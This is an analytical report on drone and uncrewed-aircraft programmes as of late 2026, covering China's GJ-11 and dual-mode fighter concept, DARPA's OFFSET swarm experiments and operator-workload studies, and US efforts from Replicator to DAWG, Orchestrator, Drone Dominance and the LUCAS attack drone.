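The most novel design at Zhuhai in December 2026 was the light dual-mode fighter, which comes in two versions, one with a cockpit and one without. Fan and Liang (2026) saw two models at the stand of AVIC, China's main state-owned aircraft maker. Their article, *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, reports a top speed of Mach 1.5, a ceiling of about 15,000 metres, and a load of roughly 600 kilograms inside the aircraft and 3,400 outside.

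Air forces have long turned old fighters into drones, and China has done it with its J-5, J-6 and J-7, often to make targets. Fu sees the plan to build crewed and uncrewed versions on one production line from the start as new. He says the United States once considered doing this with the F-35 but never did. The uncrewed version would carry fuel in place of the life-support system and many of the instruments, which should give it a longer range. Pilots would also know exactly how the drones handle, because the drones would be copies of their own aircraft. Fu imagines one crewed fighter commanding several drones.

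Only 15% of the total load, or 600 kilograms, fits inside, where it does not compromise stealth. That is three modern long-range air-to-air missiles at most, at about 200 kilograms each. Price may be the greater difficulty. American planners want a wingman to cost at most a third as much as a fighter, but a drone with a fighter's airframe and supersonic engine saves little more than the cost of the cockpit. It could be an excellent aircraft and still be too expensive to risk on the dangerous missions that make wingmen useful.

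The design has not reached the first stage of maturity, and Aviation Week calls it a concept. Fu says it would put China at the forefront "if this approach proves successful". AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026), a Reuters report from the show, notes that some of the systems on display, which include swarms and cheap strike drones, remain prototypes. Others would depend on close integration with sensors, communications and command networks. The show also encourages optimism, since Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) describes it as an effort to show strength at home and to foreign governments, and to promote exports.

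### How outsiders estimate dates and numbers

Analysts can start from a budget request to date an American wingman, but for a Chinese one they have to estimate a range. The GJ-11 can't have reached a unit before the first complete aircraft existed, which the public saw in October 2019. If the air force's film was truthful, it reached one no later than November 2025. Satellite images make the later part of that six-year range more likely. There is no date for initial operational capability (IOC), because there is no public information on how many trained crews, spare parts or cleared weapons the unit had.

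It is harder still to establish how many aircraft China has. Analysts count aircraft in satellite images, but this gives only a minimum because some will be in hangars. They also read serial numbers off fighters in photographs, which works only when censors leave them visible. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), from the Philadelphia research institute FPRI, recommends using data from China's civilian drone industry and research institutes, which it calls "a treasure trove of information". Such data can show what Chinese engineers are able to build and what they are studying, but it is less useful for estimating how many GJ-11s the air force has ordered.

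Spending estimates are the least precise guide to how many wingmen China might have. In December 2026 a Washington consultancy calculated that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). Even if that is correct, it sets only a loose upper limit, because a country with such a budget could afford hundreds of wingmen but could have spent the money on ships and missiles instead.

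The two official American reviews are less useful on this question than their standing suggests. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's annual report on the PLA called the recent buildup "historic". That confident judgement covers the PLA as a whole and does not establish that Chinese pilots can direct drones. It also dates from December 2025, before the GJ-21's trial on the Sichuan and before the GJ-11's live-fire strike became public.

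The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000, also takes a broader view. The summary of USCC's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025) mentions the Beijing parade as part of Xi Jinping's effort to assert China's place in the world, after a summit with dozens of foreign leaders. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on undersea competition, data and the AI industry, but none on air power. Commentators who cite either body as confirming a Chinese wingman force are relying on judgements about something else.

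### Ahead in airframes, unknown in software

On one reading, China is level with the United States or ahead of it. It has a stealthy drone of over ten tons that it says is in service, and a naval version has landed on a ship. It showed more new types in a single parade than the US Air Force has in its whole CCA programme, and it has the industry to build them. A foreign defence executive at Zhuhai told Reuters that, despite doubts about untested Chinese technology, "at a certain point military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous".

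The executive's advice is sound for planning, because an air force that prepares for Chinese wingmen that turn out not to work wastes some money, while one that wrongly dismisses them loses pilots. But someone comparing when each country will have working wingmen needs the most likely estimate, and worst-case planning deliberately errs toward assuming that China's will work.

One reason for scepticism is that the PLA may not use its equipment well. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS report on the PLA's readiness, accepts that China's advances are real and that its factories build aircraft quickly. But it identifies weaknesses in dynamic targeting, which means finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance, and is much of what a wingman is for. It also describes falsified training certificates and proficiency reports, and a command system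 that pairs each commander with a political commissar and may slow decisions in combat. The report draws partly on interviews with military operators from six places, including Japan, India and Taiwan, who have dealt with the PLA directly.

None of that is about the GJ-11 in particular, and Jones and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, to balance studies that they think dwell on Chinese strengths. Good software could reduce some of those weaknesses, since a drone that picks its own route needs less initiative from a junior officer. The sceptics have a better, narrower argument, which is that there is little public evidence of how reliable the GJ-11 is. When a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, the public learned the cause within weeks. A GJ-11 could have crashed repeatedly without anyone outside China knowing, so the lack of reported crashes doesn't show that it is reliable.

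The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest, because one is mostly about airframes and the other about the systems inside them. The case for China is strong on airframes, but the United States has better public evidence of a fighter pilot directing a drone. Song's remark about genuine wingmen suggests that American openness may not be the only reason for that difference. Several kinds of evidence could change this assessment.

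| What to look for | Sign of a working force | Sign that display has outrun capability |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of one base over a year | A steady number of GJ-11s, with shelters and command cabins | A few aircraft that arrive for some weeks and leave |
| Foreign tracking of Chinese flights | Drones that repeatedly fly with fighters far from the coast | Mixed formations that appear only in Chinese films |
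| Footage from a J-20S cockpit | An unbroken recording of an order and the drone's response | Short clips with the control screens out of view |
| Weapon tests | A hit on an evading aircraft, using the drone's own sensors | More undated first-shot hits on ground targets |
| Exports | A foreign buyer that publishes prices, deliveries and trial results | Models that return to the stand at every air show |

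Foreign tracking would be the most valuable evidence, because China does not control it. Japan's defence ministry regularly publishes the routes of Chinese military drones that pass near its islands, and Taiwan's defence ministry reports Chinese aircraft around Taiwan every day. Stealthy drones are harder to track, so a lack of sightings would prove little. But if China's air force planned to fly GJ-11s with J-20s over the Pacific, it would have to practise there, and foreign radar would probably detect some of those flights over several years.

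## How one person directs a hundred drones: the OFFSET experiments

In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over the Navy's China Lake test range in California. The Department of Defense called the group one of the world's largest micro-drone swarms and credited it with collective decision-making. The test was an early sign that large numbers of small drones could coordinate. It gave little evidence about whether one person could use that many on an urban military mission, a question DARPA began to study the following year.

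### A mock town and a goal of 250 vehicles

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports six field experiments of increasing difficulty, most of them in the mock towns where American soldiers practise urban combat. Two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, each built a swarm. Before the last experiment, Janes reported that both teams would try to have a single operator control more than 200 vehicles.

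That experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an Army base in Tennessee and Kentucky, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. The organisers put up 1,901 printed tags, similar to QR codes. Each stood for something a drone might find, such as a doorway, a civilian, a bomb or an enemy fighter. Some also had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a vehicle that came too close, forcing it to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it. The vehicles carried Bluetooth emitters in place of weapons.

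### From one order to five drones

Raytheon's operator wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. To survey a building, the operator pointed at it and chose a tactic called Surveil. The operator could name particular drones or leave the choice to a central program, the dispatcher, which assigned the nearest free drones with suitable cameras. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how four drones then surveyed the walls and a fifth surveyed the roof. Each climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, which reduced the risk of collision, and planned its own route. The four surveying the walls then descended, often to about five metres above the ground, to read the tags there, and all five flew home.

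The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. When one ran low, the drone flew itself back to the launch area, where people changed the battery by hand, and another drone could take over its part of the task without an order from the operator. In an Oregon State University article, Julie Adams, a roboticist on the Raytheon team, compared the operator to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

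Northrop Grumman's operator drew on a map with a mouse. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) describes one run in which nine tactics and 14 marks on the map were enough to send out every available vehicle. Northrop's vehicles relayed messages to one another, whereas Raytheon's had to stay in line of sight of a base station and lost contact behind buildings. Both systems depended on central software, and if Northrop's tactics program failed, the operator could no longer command the swarm.

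*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method, tested at an earlier OFFSET experiment, that relied less on a central program. The operator uses a tablet to mark the most important areas, and the drones communicate with one another to divide their time among them. In the worst case, each drone carries on as if it were searching alone.

### Measuring the operator's workload

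*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the two people who took turns directing Raytheon's swarm at Fort Campbell. A chest strap recorded the operator's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate several kinds of workload, which the researchers combined every five seconds into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, the researchers also asked the operators to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

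Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, though the researchers report 3.2%. They answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but the results varied widely between shifts.

| Shift, November 2021 | Real vehicles available | Simulated vehicles | Operators | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 1 | 7.7% |
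| 17th, 12:00 | 81 | Up to 125 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 | 50 | 2, one measured | 0% |

The number of vehicles predicted workload poorly. The highest share of overload came in a shift with only 26 vehicles, all simulated, which the team ran in a hotel conference room because of rain. On the 16th, overload reached 16% in the first 35 minutes, while important visitors watched and the operator tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. It fell to about 5% after the visitors left. The longest unbroken overload, on the 17th, lasted four and a quarter minutes, while the operator was trying to issue orders through a system that kept failing.

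The operators' accounts help explain this pattern. Both found it tiring to pick vehicles one by one, which they had to do whenever they could not rely on the dispatcher. In some shifts the dispatcher might assign a real drone to a task meant for a simulated one, which could have endangered people in the launch area. At another point the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, which one operator described as "flying blind."

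The 3.1% is probably close to a best case. Both operators had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a newly trained soldier would probably find the work harder. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, which they expected to be a major part of the job, using average values from a model of a person supervising one drone. Stress, on the other hand, can inflate the scores, because it raises the heart rate and can look like physical effort.

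Routine work seems easier. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) studied pilots supervising delivery drones and found that their overall workload never came near the same threshold of 60. Those pilots did not have to plan an assault or deal with vehicles that a simulated enemy had disabled.

### How many vehicles took part

The Raytheon team planned to bring at least 250 real vehicles to Fort Campbell but had only 183, and many of those did not fly in any given shift. On the 16th the team set out 91 and planned to launch them all at once, but only 74 left during the 35-minute visit. The operator directed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, after the team added 30 simulated ones. The study's figure of 100 robots therefore includes both real and simulated vehicles.

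On the 17th the team planned to use 118 real vehicles, but network failures grounded almost all of them for the first hour and a half. Gusts reached 28 miles per hour that day, and after the drones launched, some of the cheapest model, which cost about $750 each, fell out of the sky. On the 18th the two operators together deployed 110 of the 190 real and simulated vehicles available. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones. No single-operator shift in the study's records had that many real vehicles, so the figure may come from one of the shifts the researchers did not measure.

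Northrop Grumman has the stronger claim to controlling more than 100 real vehicles. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator controlled 174 at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, but they did not measure that operator's workload. A commander, a robot-health engineer, an operations officer, a network specialist and eight or nine field staff supported the operator. Counting everyone, there were roughly 13 vehicles per person. The team expects to need fewer field staff as the hardware improves.

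The launch area was another constraint. The vehicles' satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the Raytheon team kept them five metres apart on the ground. At that spacing, 250 vehicles in a square grid need about 6,250 square metres, nearly the area of a football pitch. DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. Drones blocked by others had to hover while they looked for a new route, which used up their short battery life.

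### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure in 2003, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure it in experiments. In its usual form the formula is:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If a drone can be left for 300 seconds and each interaction takes 30, the operator can attend to ten other drones before the first needs attention again. The fan-out, the number of drones one person can direct, is therefore 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11. That fits earlier research cited by Taranta and colleagues, in which one person could command eight to twelve robots.

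Better drones alone would not raise this figure to 100. With 30-second interactions, each drone would have to work unattended for almost 50 minutes, far longer than the OFFSET drones could stay in the air. Even if each drone could work unattended for 20 minutes, the operator would have only about 12 seconds for each interaction.

Group tactics avoid the limit because a single order can direct many drones. If an operator takes 30 seconds to order five drones to survey a building and can then leave them alone for 300 seconds, the operator can still manage only 11 groups, but those groups contain 55 drones. With 20 drones in each group, the total is 220. The operator's workload grows with the number of groups, and adding a drone to an existing group barely increases it.

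This works only if the drones can coordinate without the operator. Taranta and colleagues give the example of an operator controlling two robots that push a box, who has to switch back and forth between them to keep it straight. In such tasks the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of robots. If the software fails, the operator must again control the drones individually, and assigning 60 of them at 30 seconds each takes half an hour.

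The number of drones one person can direct also depends on how much the operator trusts them. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator believes it can. If the drones in the example can work alone for 300 seconds but the operator checks them every 150, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6. The researchers found that the standard formulas overestimate how many robots people manage.

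A swarm in combat would also lose drones, but having fewer to watch may not make the operator's work feel easier. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, they tended to report the same or higher workload than for an unchanged swarm of the same size. Slight growth had the opposite effect. The pattern disappeared when the size changed more, and sudden large increases made answers less accurate. Software could report a missing drone automatically, so the result is more informative about attention than about command. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one maximum swarm size for all tasks.

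### What the tags left out

OFFSET did not test a swarm against an enemy who could hide, shoot down drones or change plans when the swarm appeared. Tags stood in for people and objects, although the organisers altered some of them between shifts. The tags were also easy to recognise, and Adams and colleagues warn that a system that had to identify real people and objects would make more mistakes and could give the operator more work. Live video might help the operator check what a drone had found, but in earlier experiments the team found the pictures too poor and the network too limited for it to be of much use outdoors.

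The swarms got further with reconnaissance than with fighting. In a run with 100 vehicles, Northrop's swarm registered about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes. But positioning and sensing errors kept its ground robots from entering buildings, so the team took part mainly in the first phase of a four-phase mission that was meant to end with seizing key ground.

The experiments also did not include deliberate jamming, and the Raytheon team's design assumed that the operator had a reliable link. DARPA addressed that problem in another programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising teams of aircraft, CODE let one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, and some of its trials took place without communications or GPS. CODE tested harder conditions with far fewer vehicles, and neither programme showed that one person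 could direct a hundred drones while an enemy jammed them.

OFFSET reached the second rung of the maturity ladder, where drones coordinate in flight under one person's direction. DARPA's more recent work is on a smaller scale. In October 2026, four ground vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky worked as a team to detect, track and engage simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A human operator had to approve every engagement.

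That requirement could bring back the limit that group tactics avoid. One order can send 100 drones to search a town, but if each finds a different target, the operator has 100 decisions to make. At 30 seconds each, those decisions would take 50 minutes, and drones like those at Fort Campbell would have run out of battery and landed by then. The plain-language software that the Pentagon wants from its Orchestrator challenge could help operators give orders faster, but it would not by itself help them judge more quickly whether a target is the right one.

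## American swarm programmes from Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The OFFSET experiments ended in 2021 with one operator directing more than a hundred vehicles while a crew of specialists kept them running. The Pentagon's next big drone effort, Replicator, focused on quantity. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that it would give American forces "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It delivered hundreds in that time. Its successors have ordered tens of thousands of drones and requested tens of billions of dollars from Congress. But by the start of December 2026, there was little public evidence that any ordinary American unit had drones that coordinate with one another in flight.

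### Replicator's hundreds

Hicks started Replicator to offset China's advantage in numbers. "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own," she said at the launch. According to The Washington Times (2025), officials worked out the military goals with US Indo-Pacific Command. Its leader, Admiral Samuel Paparo, wants enough drones around the Taiwan Strait to create a "hellscape" in which Chinese forces could hardly operate. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the programme. Its early purchases included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Ukraine has used extensively. In November 2024 it added two small drones, PDW's C-100 and Anduril's Ghost-X.

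Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's drone work until that summer, said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that "thousands more on contract" were still in production, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. The Pentagon did not confirm either statement. It also classified the target number, and some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that nobody had given it to them. Outsiders can therefore tell that the programme missed its goal, but not by how much.

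The budget suggests these drones were not very cheap. Hicks planned to spend $1 billion over fiscal 2024 and 2025, which would average $250,000 each for 4,000 drones, or $100,000 each for 10,000. The true prices were lower, because some of the contracts were for software and components. But the Pentagon now hopes to pay about $3,000 for a small attack drone and pays about $35,000 for a long-range one.

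People involved disagree about why deliveries were late. Some industry sources told The Washington Times that the Pentagon's buying process made it very hard to get from a contract to a fielded system in the time Hicks allowed. Others blamed DIU for favouring companies new to defence, some of which had only prototypes to offer. Wildfires in California may have slowed some factories. One former official said the Trump administration treated a Biden-era programme as "an extremely low priority", and another said DIU had to buy drones itself because the armed services were buying fewer. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and many had an interest in blaming someone else. If Allen is right that thousands of drones were on contract, the main delay came in making and delivering them, which fits the complaint that some companies had only prototypes.

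Replicator's defenders argue that the number of drones was only half the purpose. Doug Beck, who led DIU until August 2025, said the other half was helping the Pentagon build the "muscle" to deliver quickly and repeatedly. He saw Pete Hegseth's overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025 as taking that change further. Replicator's influence on the overhaul is hard to test, since the war in Ukraine would have pushed any defence secretary towards faster buying. The thousands of drones on contract are a better defence of the programme, because delivery in the third year instead of the second would still be quick by Pentagon standards, if the drones did arrive.

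Delivering the drones on time would not have produced a swarm either. According to Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, the chosen drones had persistent technical faults and connected poorly with existing command systems, and the programme never obtained software that could direct large mixed groups. Some Replicator contracts did cover software, so the criticism is presumably that they produced nothing usable in time. A Senate staff member quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) described a more basic problem, that the Pentagon was "buying assets" without a coherent way to build units around them and send those units to commanders.

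### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and its $54.6 billion

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in 2025 and moved its drone work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command, the headquarters for America's special forces. Some of The Washington Times's sources feared the other services would lose access to the work. Others thought special forces were well suited to trying new equipment quickly. Major General Steven M. Marks, the group's director, described to senators how operators and engineers work side by side to find the limits of the technology (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026).

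DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. In April, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. Of that, $1 billion was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The administration wanted this bill to add $350 billion to defence spending.

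Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, defended the choice, saying that reconciliation money stays available for longer and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. According to Defense One's commentary, the money is available for up to five years. The extra time would help an office that lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit $54.6 billion in a single year. But 98% of the request would disappear if the reconciliation bill failed.

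The entire request was for research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure for the Joint Staff, said the Pentagon can buy equipment with such money but typically doesn't buy a large batch of any one thing. Even with full funding, most of DAWG's work would not have reached a production contract.

*‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators who write the spending bills had doubts about the reconciliation bill's prospects. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported the same month that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone money. By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had published their versions of the budget, and none had dealt with the $350 billion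 (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*).

The House and Senate bills fund DAWG differently. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion, the amount in the ordinary request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republicans, lists an additional $3 billion in ordinary funding. It also says that the committee spread its drone and counter-drone money across the services, so DAWG may not control all of it. The senators object more to the funding method than to its purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady yearly increases and cannot come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

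| Outcome for fiscal 2027 | Money for DAWG | Multiple of 2026 | Share of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request, with reconciliation | $54.6 billion | 242 | 100% |
| Senate appropriators' bill | $3 billion, or $4 billion if this is on top of the ordinary request | 13 or 18 | 5% or 7% |
| House appropriators' bill | $1 billion | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Stopgap funding at the 2026 level | $225.9 million | 1 | 0.4% |

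The full request now looks out of reach. On 23 November 2026, nearly two months into the fiscal year, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that he expected total defence spending to be nearer $1 trillion than the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). Congress had still not settled the ordinary budget either, and it has shown no sign of granting the $54.6 billion that headlines report for the swarm programme. The House's $1 billion would still be more than four times DAWG's funding the year before, which is rapid growth for almost any Pentagon programme.

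Marks, by then a lieutenant general, said in September that his greatest concern was getting no funding and losing momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). He would not describe the programmes at stake, because all of DAWG's systems are classified. But he described a special forces exercise in Alabama where soldiers used six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills, and said he wanted to standardise on one or two. That problem has to be solved before one person can direct a mixed swarm, which isn't possible if every type of drone needs its own controller and trained operator.

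### The Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon has tried to solve the same problem with software. On 13 January 2026 DIU, DAWG and the Navy opened the $100 million Orchestrator challenge. Entries have to accept orders by voice, text and touch and work with drones of any make. Companies had until 25 January to apply.

A commander might tell a swarm, "Watch the northern beach until dawn and tell me about any boat that lands." The software has to extract the area, the deadline, what to look for and when to report. It must then work out which drones can see in the dark and reach the beach, give each a stretch of sand, and send replacements as batteries run down. Speaking the order would be much quicker than clicking through menus for each drone, but ordinary speech doesn't force the commander to be exact, as a menu does. If the software counts a fisherman's dinghy as a boat, the commander gets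 useless alerts all night, and if it misunderstands "northern", every drone goes to the wrong beach.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, said in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) that the human must always know "what the system is doing and why". The software could meet this requirement by showing the commander its plan on a map before any drone moves, but that would take up some of the time that plain-language orders are meant to save.

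DIU chose companies for the challenge only before the first round, which it calls a sprint. Each sprint covers a more complex part of the problem, and a company that fails one drops out. Those that succeed can move straight to follow-on contracts. The launch announcement doesn't give the content or pass mark of any sprint. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised that companies would have to prove their software alongside operators in an operational environment. He did not say how many drones would take part or whether anyone would jam them.

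On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the Orchestrator programme, but did not explain what that meant. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the announcement, which names a team leader, Major Zack Laser, but no companies, vehicles or test results. The Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge ends. Ten months after the launch, outsiders had less evidence about the Orchestrator than about OFFSET, whose researchers published the number of vehicles, the failures and the operators' heart rates.

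Earlier American demonstrations set a low bar, which is part of the difficulty. According to Defense One, the Navy's SWARM trials used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres. Even if Orchestrator succeeds, it might only send drones on separate tasks, so the results will need to show whether the drones also adjusted to one another.

### Drone Dominance and its 200,000 drones

Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's largest drone order, is a two-year, $1.1 billion programme to buy cheap one-way attack drones from American factories. Most of these drones need a pilot each. Companies compete in four rounds called gauntlets, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers after each round.

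Soldiers tried the first-round entries at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March 2026, and the Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones. In qualifying trials for the second round, 49 companies brought 79 types of drone to Camp Grayling in Michigan, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, published by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Officials planned to order 60,000 more drones in September and intend to supply troops with more than 200,000 by 2027. They want the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000 as orders grow. At those prices, 200,000 drones would cost between $600 million and $1 billion, which fits the budget.

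Far fewer drones had been delivered. When the Pentagon published that account in mid-2026, it had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. The programme's orders for 30,000 exceeded Replicator's, but Replicator also had thousands of drones on contract when its deadline passed.

A photograph from Fort Benning shows a soldier using a headset and controller to fly one of these first-person-view drones. At three to six people per drone, as in Ukraine, an army that wanted 1,000 in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people to fly and support them. Each drone can be used only once, so a stock of 200,000 lets those crews keep attacking for weeks, but it doesn't reduce the number of people each attack requires.

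The Pentagon calls the drones "artificial intelligence-enabled", which probably explains why people describe the programme as a swarm effort. But AI can greatly improve a single drone without connecting it to any others, for instance by keeping its camera locked on a tank and steering it over the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Even a thousand drones with that feature would not be a swarm unless they also coordinated with one another.

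Coordination could come later if the software can run on a cheap drone and the drone has a radio to communicate with others nearby. Both add weight and cost, which makes a price of $3,000 harder to reach. According to Marks, DAWG is supposed to connect these purchases to wider military plans. However, the published account of the gauntlets covers long-range strikes, close assaults, night operations and confined spaces, and mentions no test in which drones must work together. Manufacturers competing on price therefore have little reason to add coordination.

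### LUCAS in combat and LUCAS as a swarm

The Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is a one-way attack drone that the American company SpektreWorks built by copying the Iranian Shahed-136. It is about ten feet long, costs around $35,000, and has roughly half the range of the Shahed, which can fly more than 1,000 miles. LUCAS has already been used in combat, but its swarm software is still in development.

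US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a LUCAS squadron there by November 2025, and a Navy ship launched one of the drones in the Gulf that December. American forces then fired LUCAS drones at Iran in the opening salvos of Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called them "indispensable" (Newdick, 2026, *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*). Cooper had commanded the operation, so he was informed but not impartial, and he did not say how many targets the drones hit.

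Newdick writes that the Americans fired "a large number" of LUCAS drones, but DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* reports that Michael said in March that the military had initially produced only dozens. Either the opening salvo was small compared with Russia's attacks on Ukraine, which can involve hundreds of drones a night, or production had grown before the war began.

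Nothing in these accounts suggests that the drones coordinated in flight, and Newdick describes the ones used against Iran as lacking AI pilots. LUCAS has reached the top rung of the maturity ladder, use in combat, as a one-way attack drone, but it had not publicly reached even the second rung as a swarm, in which drones coordinate under one person's direction.

Work on the swarm became public in May 2026, when Shield AI announced that the Pentagon's research office had chosen it to put its Hivemind autonomy software on LUCAS. The company also offers Hivemind for American wingmen. Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* describes a contract within a pilot programme, but the company would not tell DefenseScoop whether the selection was tied to an existing contract. Shield AI was one of several shortlisted companies, so others may be working on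 the same aircraft.

In a LUCAS group, drones within sight of one another could share information by radio. A few could also carry small satellite terminals, which some LUCAS drones already have, and relay messages between the group and an operator who might be on another continent. The operator would set the objective and decide on strikes, and Hivemind would handle routes, spacing and the division of tasks. If air defences destroyed one drone, the others could take over its tasks.

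This arrangement saves money because most of the drones don't need a satellite terminal, but an enemy could cut the operator off from the entire group by jamming or shooting down the few relays. The remaining drones could then continue with their last orders or give up the attack. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI compared the strike decision to launching a cruise missile, in that a person makes the choice and the AI helps to carry it out. If strikes work that way, losing the link matters little when the target is a building, but much more when it is a vehicle that may have moved during the flight.

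Tseng's main argument for the software is economic. If a target takes 10 or 20 cheap drones, he told Newdick, "they're no longer that cheap". The arithmetic bears this out. If each drone hits with probability *p* and the drones succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hit from *n* drones is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A commander who wants that chance to be at least 90% would need:

| Chance that one drone hits | Drones needed | Cost at $35,000 each |
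|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | $770,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 11 | $385,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 | $140,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 | $35,000 |

Raising the chance of a hit from one in ten to one in two cuts the cost by more than 80%, so most of the saving comes from a modest improvement. Shield AI claims a much larger one. It says its software took one-way attack drones in Ukraine from hitting one time in ten to hitting every time. But Shield AI sells the software, and no drone that has to pass working air defences is likely to hit every time.

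The figure would not be evidence for swarming even if it were accurate. A drone that recognises its target by camera when jamming blocks GPS will hit more often whether or not it communicates with other drones. Coordination helps in a different way, by making the drones' results depend on one another, whereas the formula treats them as independent. Drones that arrive together from several directions can give a defender too little time to shoot at all of them, and drones that share what they see can avoid attacking a target that another has already destroyed. A useful trial would therefore compare a coordinated group with the same number of AI-guided drones flying separately.

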